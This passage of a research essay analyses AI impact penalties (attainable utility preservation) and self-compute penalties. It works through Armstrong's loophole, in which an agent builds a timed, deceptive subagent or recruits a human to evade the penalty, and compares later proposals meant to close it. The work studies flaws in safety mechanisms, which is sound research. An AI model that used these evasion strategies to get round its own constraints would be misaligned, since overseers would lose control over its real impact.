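Armstrong (2020), in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, traces the incentive to the fact that these measures calculate impact by searching over the agent's own possible policies. A penalty that depends only on states of the world gives the agent no reason to limit its future actions. Armstrong qualifies this result by noting that an agent that can't turn south is practically the same as an agent in a state of the world where trying to turn south has no effect. A penalty can therefore depend only on states of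 the world and still give the agent an incentive to put its future self into such a state.

### Turner's reply

Three days after Armstrong's illustrated post, Turner proposed a revised penalty. An agent wants power in order to do better at its own goal, so he replaced the auxiliary goals with the agent's own task:

Penalty = max( G(a) − G(∅), 0 ) / L

G(a) is how well the agent could expect to do at its task from the next turn onwards if it takes action a, and L is what it would lose by idling for one turn. Only gains in the agent's future prospects are penalized, so it can freely collect rewards and use up opportunities. Dividing by L keeps the penalty from vanishing when the gains are tiny. In a test level with an off-switch, the earlier formula let the agent disable the switch whenever ω was 1 or less, while the revised formula let it do so only when ω was 0.125 or less.

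Turner thought this ruled out Armstrong's trick, because a subagent that holds down its maker's measured ability to reach the goal must also get in the way of reaching it. The agent would therefore have no reason to build the subagent.

Armstrong answered that the penalty is still zero whenever the agent does nothing, so only the building phase matters. The agent programs the subagent to wait one turn if it is finished on time, and to start immediately if it is finished one turn late. At every stage, working and idling then lead to the same expected result, so the penalty for working is zero. Turner listed this among the remaining problems with his proposal and broadly accepted the general diagnosis.

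Neither of them applied the revised penalty to the gridworld, but the calculation is short. Each step that brings A closer to the blue button incurs a penalty of about ω, except the last, which uses up the reward. With ω at 0.125, A would incur at least about 0.8 in penalties by walking there, for a reward of less than 0.7. Taking the winding corridor doesn't help, because A still has to close the same distance. Building the subagent incurs no penalty, and the agent doesn't need the timing trick here, because the parts lie on the side of A away from the blue button. The subagent can't get there faster than A could, so switching it on doesn't improve A's prospects. A then stands still while the subagent earns the reward. Armstrong's construction therefore still works under the revised penalty, and in this world the revision makes it more attractive.

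Turner expected at the time that the problem would prove to be a fixable design flaw, as several earlier objections had. The difficulty lies in the definition of doing nothing, and in the 2021 interview he still had no general account of what makes a good inaction policy. He had also become less hopeful about impact penalties for very capable AI, but for another reason. He expected competing companies to keep raising even a reliable limit on impact until somebody went too far.

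### Later attempts to cover subagents

Several later proposals deal with subagents by assuming that the designer can recognize when an agent creates one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five ranked objectives, with a version of AUP fourth, above the task itself. Starting a subagent is an explicit action, and every subagent inherits the same five objectives. The penalty also scores features of the world directly, such as whether the off-switch works, so it depends less on who causes a change. But Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever break the safety conditions. His guarantee therefore depends on subagents inheriting the objectives, and a robot assembled from spare parts would inherit them only if the designer had classed assembling it as starting a subagent.

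*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) takes a similar approach to shutdown. It penalizes actions that create agents which would resist correction, and assumes the designer knows which actions these are. It leaves a full definition to other work, but suggests that for now the list might consist of training a neural network on an unsuitable goal.

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) supports the other half of Armstrong's result. It considers penalties that preserve an agent's flexibility, which resemble a penalty for losing power. It predicts that in an uncertain world with limited resources, an agent under such a penalty will build only subagents that it can easily stop or redirect. It also notes that in some competitive situations, building an unstoppable subagent can be the winning move.

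*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP but adjusts the penalty's weight during operation to control how often the agent breaks its limits. It also allows other scoring functions in place of attainable utility. Adjusting the weight alone would not stop Armstrong's subagent, because the weight multiplies a penalty of zero.

### The two loopholes side by side

No published work seems to compare this loophole with the one in a self-compute penalty. The points below are inferences from the two definitions and from Armstrong's examples.

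Both penalties are indexical, and both fail because a helper is not the agent they refer to. A self-compute penalty counts what the agent has done, so the agent can escape it by using any service outside the system boundary. Attainable utility depends on what the agent could do, so to escape an impact penalty based on it, the helper must also behave correctly in a situation that never happens, in which the agent turns to pursuing an auxiliary goal. An ordinary service is unlikely to do that by accident, so the agent needs a specially written program, whereas the player in the ticket machine needed only a simple instruction.

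The helpers also differ in what they do. An agent can escape a self-compute penalty by using a helper that only answers questions, and still take the actions itself. Delegating the planning doesn't help an agent escape the AUP penalty, which applies to carrying out the plan, so the helper has to act in the world.

AUP and a self-compute penalty give an agent opposite incentives about controlling its helpers. AUP penalizes gains in power, so an obedient helper counts as an extension of the agent, along with everything the helper can reach. This encourages the agent to release a helper that nobody directs. A self-compute penalty counts only the thinking that goes into giving orders, and an obedient helper is easier to use. This encourages the agent to keep its helpers under its control, where people can perhaps stop them by stopping the agent. Releasing an undirected helper looks like the worse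 outcome, although keeping obedient helpers is much easier to bring about.

Armstrong's general diagnosis does not apply to computation. A robot that disables its own steering lowers its attainable utility and can then take a route that the penalty would otherwise have ruled out. An agent that forbids itself long searches only does what the self-compute penalty is meant to achieve. An agent escapes that penalty by instead gaining an option, such as delegating the search.

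A heavier penalty also affects the two loopholes differently. In the ticket machine, a heavy penalty on thinking discourages delegation. In the gridworld, a high ω makes building the subagent worthwhile. With ω at zero, A would walk down the short corridor itself and score about 0.63, because spending five turns building the subagent would score only 0.49. Raising ω lowers the score for walking but not for building, so a designer who raises it because such an agent is doing too much would make the problem worse.

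Adding the subagent to the formula isn't enough to repair either penalty, because the designer would first have to define a subagent. Armstrong considers a penalty that also measures what the subagent could do, then replaces the subagent with a boulder that A sets rolling towards the blue button. A robot could have turned south to the red button, but it makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to. Yet a robot programmed to go straight ahead is no more able to turn than the boulder is. The boulder matters for an impact measure because of where it ends up, but it matters for a self-compute penalty only if the agent reads an answer from its path, so a test that works for one penalty would not solve the problem for the other.

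Impact measures have a better solution to this problem. Under the inaction baseline, twenty billion questions needs no definition of a subagent, because it counts a changed fact the same way whether a robot, a boulder or a person changed it. The counterpart for thinking is a penalty on extra computation anywhere in the world, but that penalty misses the hired analyst. The broader measure has a drawback for impact too. One reader of Armstrong's post suggested that AUP drop the comparison with doing nothing, and pointed out that the agent would then want to stop people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals. The reader added that the formula has a loophole because it doesn't distinguish between humans and subagents.

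The helper can be a person in both cases. Naiff and Goel observe that an agent could escape an indexical impact measure by persuading a human to act for it instead of building anything.

### Using both penalties at once

A designer could penalize both thinking and impact, so that the agent maximizes V − λC_A − ω × Penalty. Each penalty might make the other harder to evade. A powerful helper adds to what the agent can do, so an impact measure might penalize acquiring one. Designing a subagent that evades an impact measure takes thought, which the self-compute term penalizes.

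Armstrong's gridworld gives some support to the first hope. If A has an obedient robot standing beside the red button, A's attainable utility rises from 0.66 to 0.95, and A incurs a penalty. But the helpers that defeat a self-compute penalty do so by thinking for the agent, and exact attainable utility already assumes that the agent would pursue each auxiliary goal as well as possible. Suppose A doesn't know the way to the red button and would need 20 turns to find it alone, but only eight with directions from a route planner. The exact formula gives 0.66 with or without the planner, because it assumes that A walks straight to the button, so A can use the planner without a penalty.

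A real system would have to estimate attainable utility from what the agent can work out. Estimated this way, the planner raises attainable utility from 0.36 to 0.66, and the impact measure penalizes the increase if the planner is new. If the planner was available all along, the idle agent in the baseline could also have consulted it a turn later, so the comparison is between 0.66 and 0.63 and the penalty almost disappears. The impact measure therefore imposes a substantial penalty only for a helper that the agent has to build or acquire. It barely penalizes the use of a subagent listed among the agent's tools or a service that anyone can call, and those helpers make a self-compute penalty easiest to escape.

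A compute penalty probably wouldn't deter A from building the deceptive subagent in the gridworld. The subagent's program has two lines, to wait two turns and then to head for the blue button. Building takes five turns, waiting two and walking nine, and the plan earns 0.44, against 0.24 if A walks the winding corridor itself. At the earlier rate of 0.00001 per unit of computation, designing the subagent would have to take about 20,000 units more than planning the walk to cancel this advantage. The penalty may even favour the subagent, because A has to choose its way through 28 moves if it walks but needs no thought once the subagent is running. A can then minimize both the impact penalty and the compute penalty by staying idle while the subagent acts. Extending the compute penalty to A's descendants makes little difference here, since the subagent has a shorter route to plan.

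Keeping A's prospects steady on thousands of auxiliary goals sounds like a lot of design work, but A could leave most of it to the subagent. Armstrong explained to a reader that the subagent can have the same goal as A, including the penalty, as long as the penalty still refers to A. The subagent then works out how to keep that penalty low, and its computation is not part of C_A. There is still some protection because, by Kinniment's point about search, A may settle for the winding corridor first, but only if A doesn't already know that it can build a subagent.

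A self-compute penalty may work better paired with a record of outside effects than with attainable utility. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme that prices an agent's actions when they alter designated parts of the outside world compared with doing nothing. Payments, emails and database changes are priced, but reasoning and generating text are not. Together, the penalty and the scheme would cover the agent's own thinking and much of its delegation, since delegating usually involves a message or a payment. They would not cover a subagent that runs on the same system and only reads and writes text, so the designer would also need a ledger of the agent's descendants.

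Such a ledger can track risk as well as computation. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) divides a risk budget by the same rule as a token budget. A whole tree of subagents shares one budget for the probability of causing harm, because each subagent with the authority to act adds another chance of an irreversible mistake. In Armstrong's gridworld, a shared ledger would charge the subagent's actions to the same account as A's, provided that someone had recorded the subagent as such when A attached its legs.
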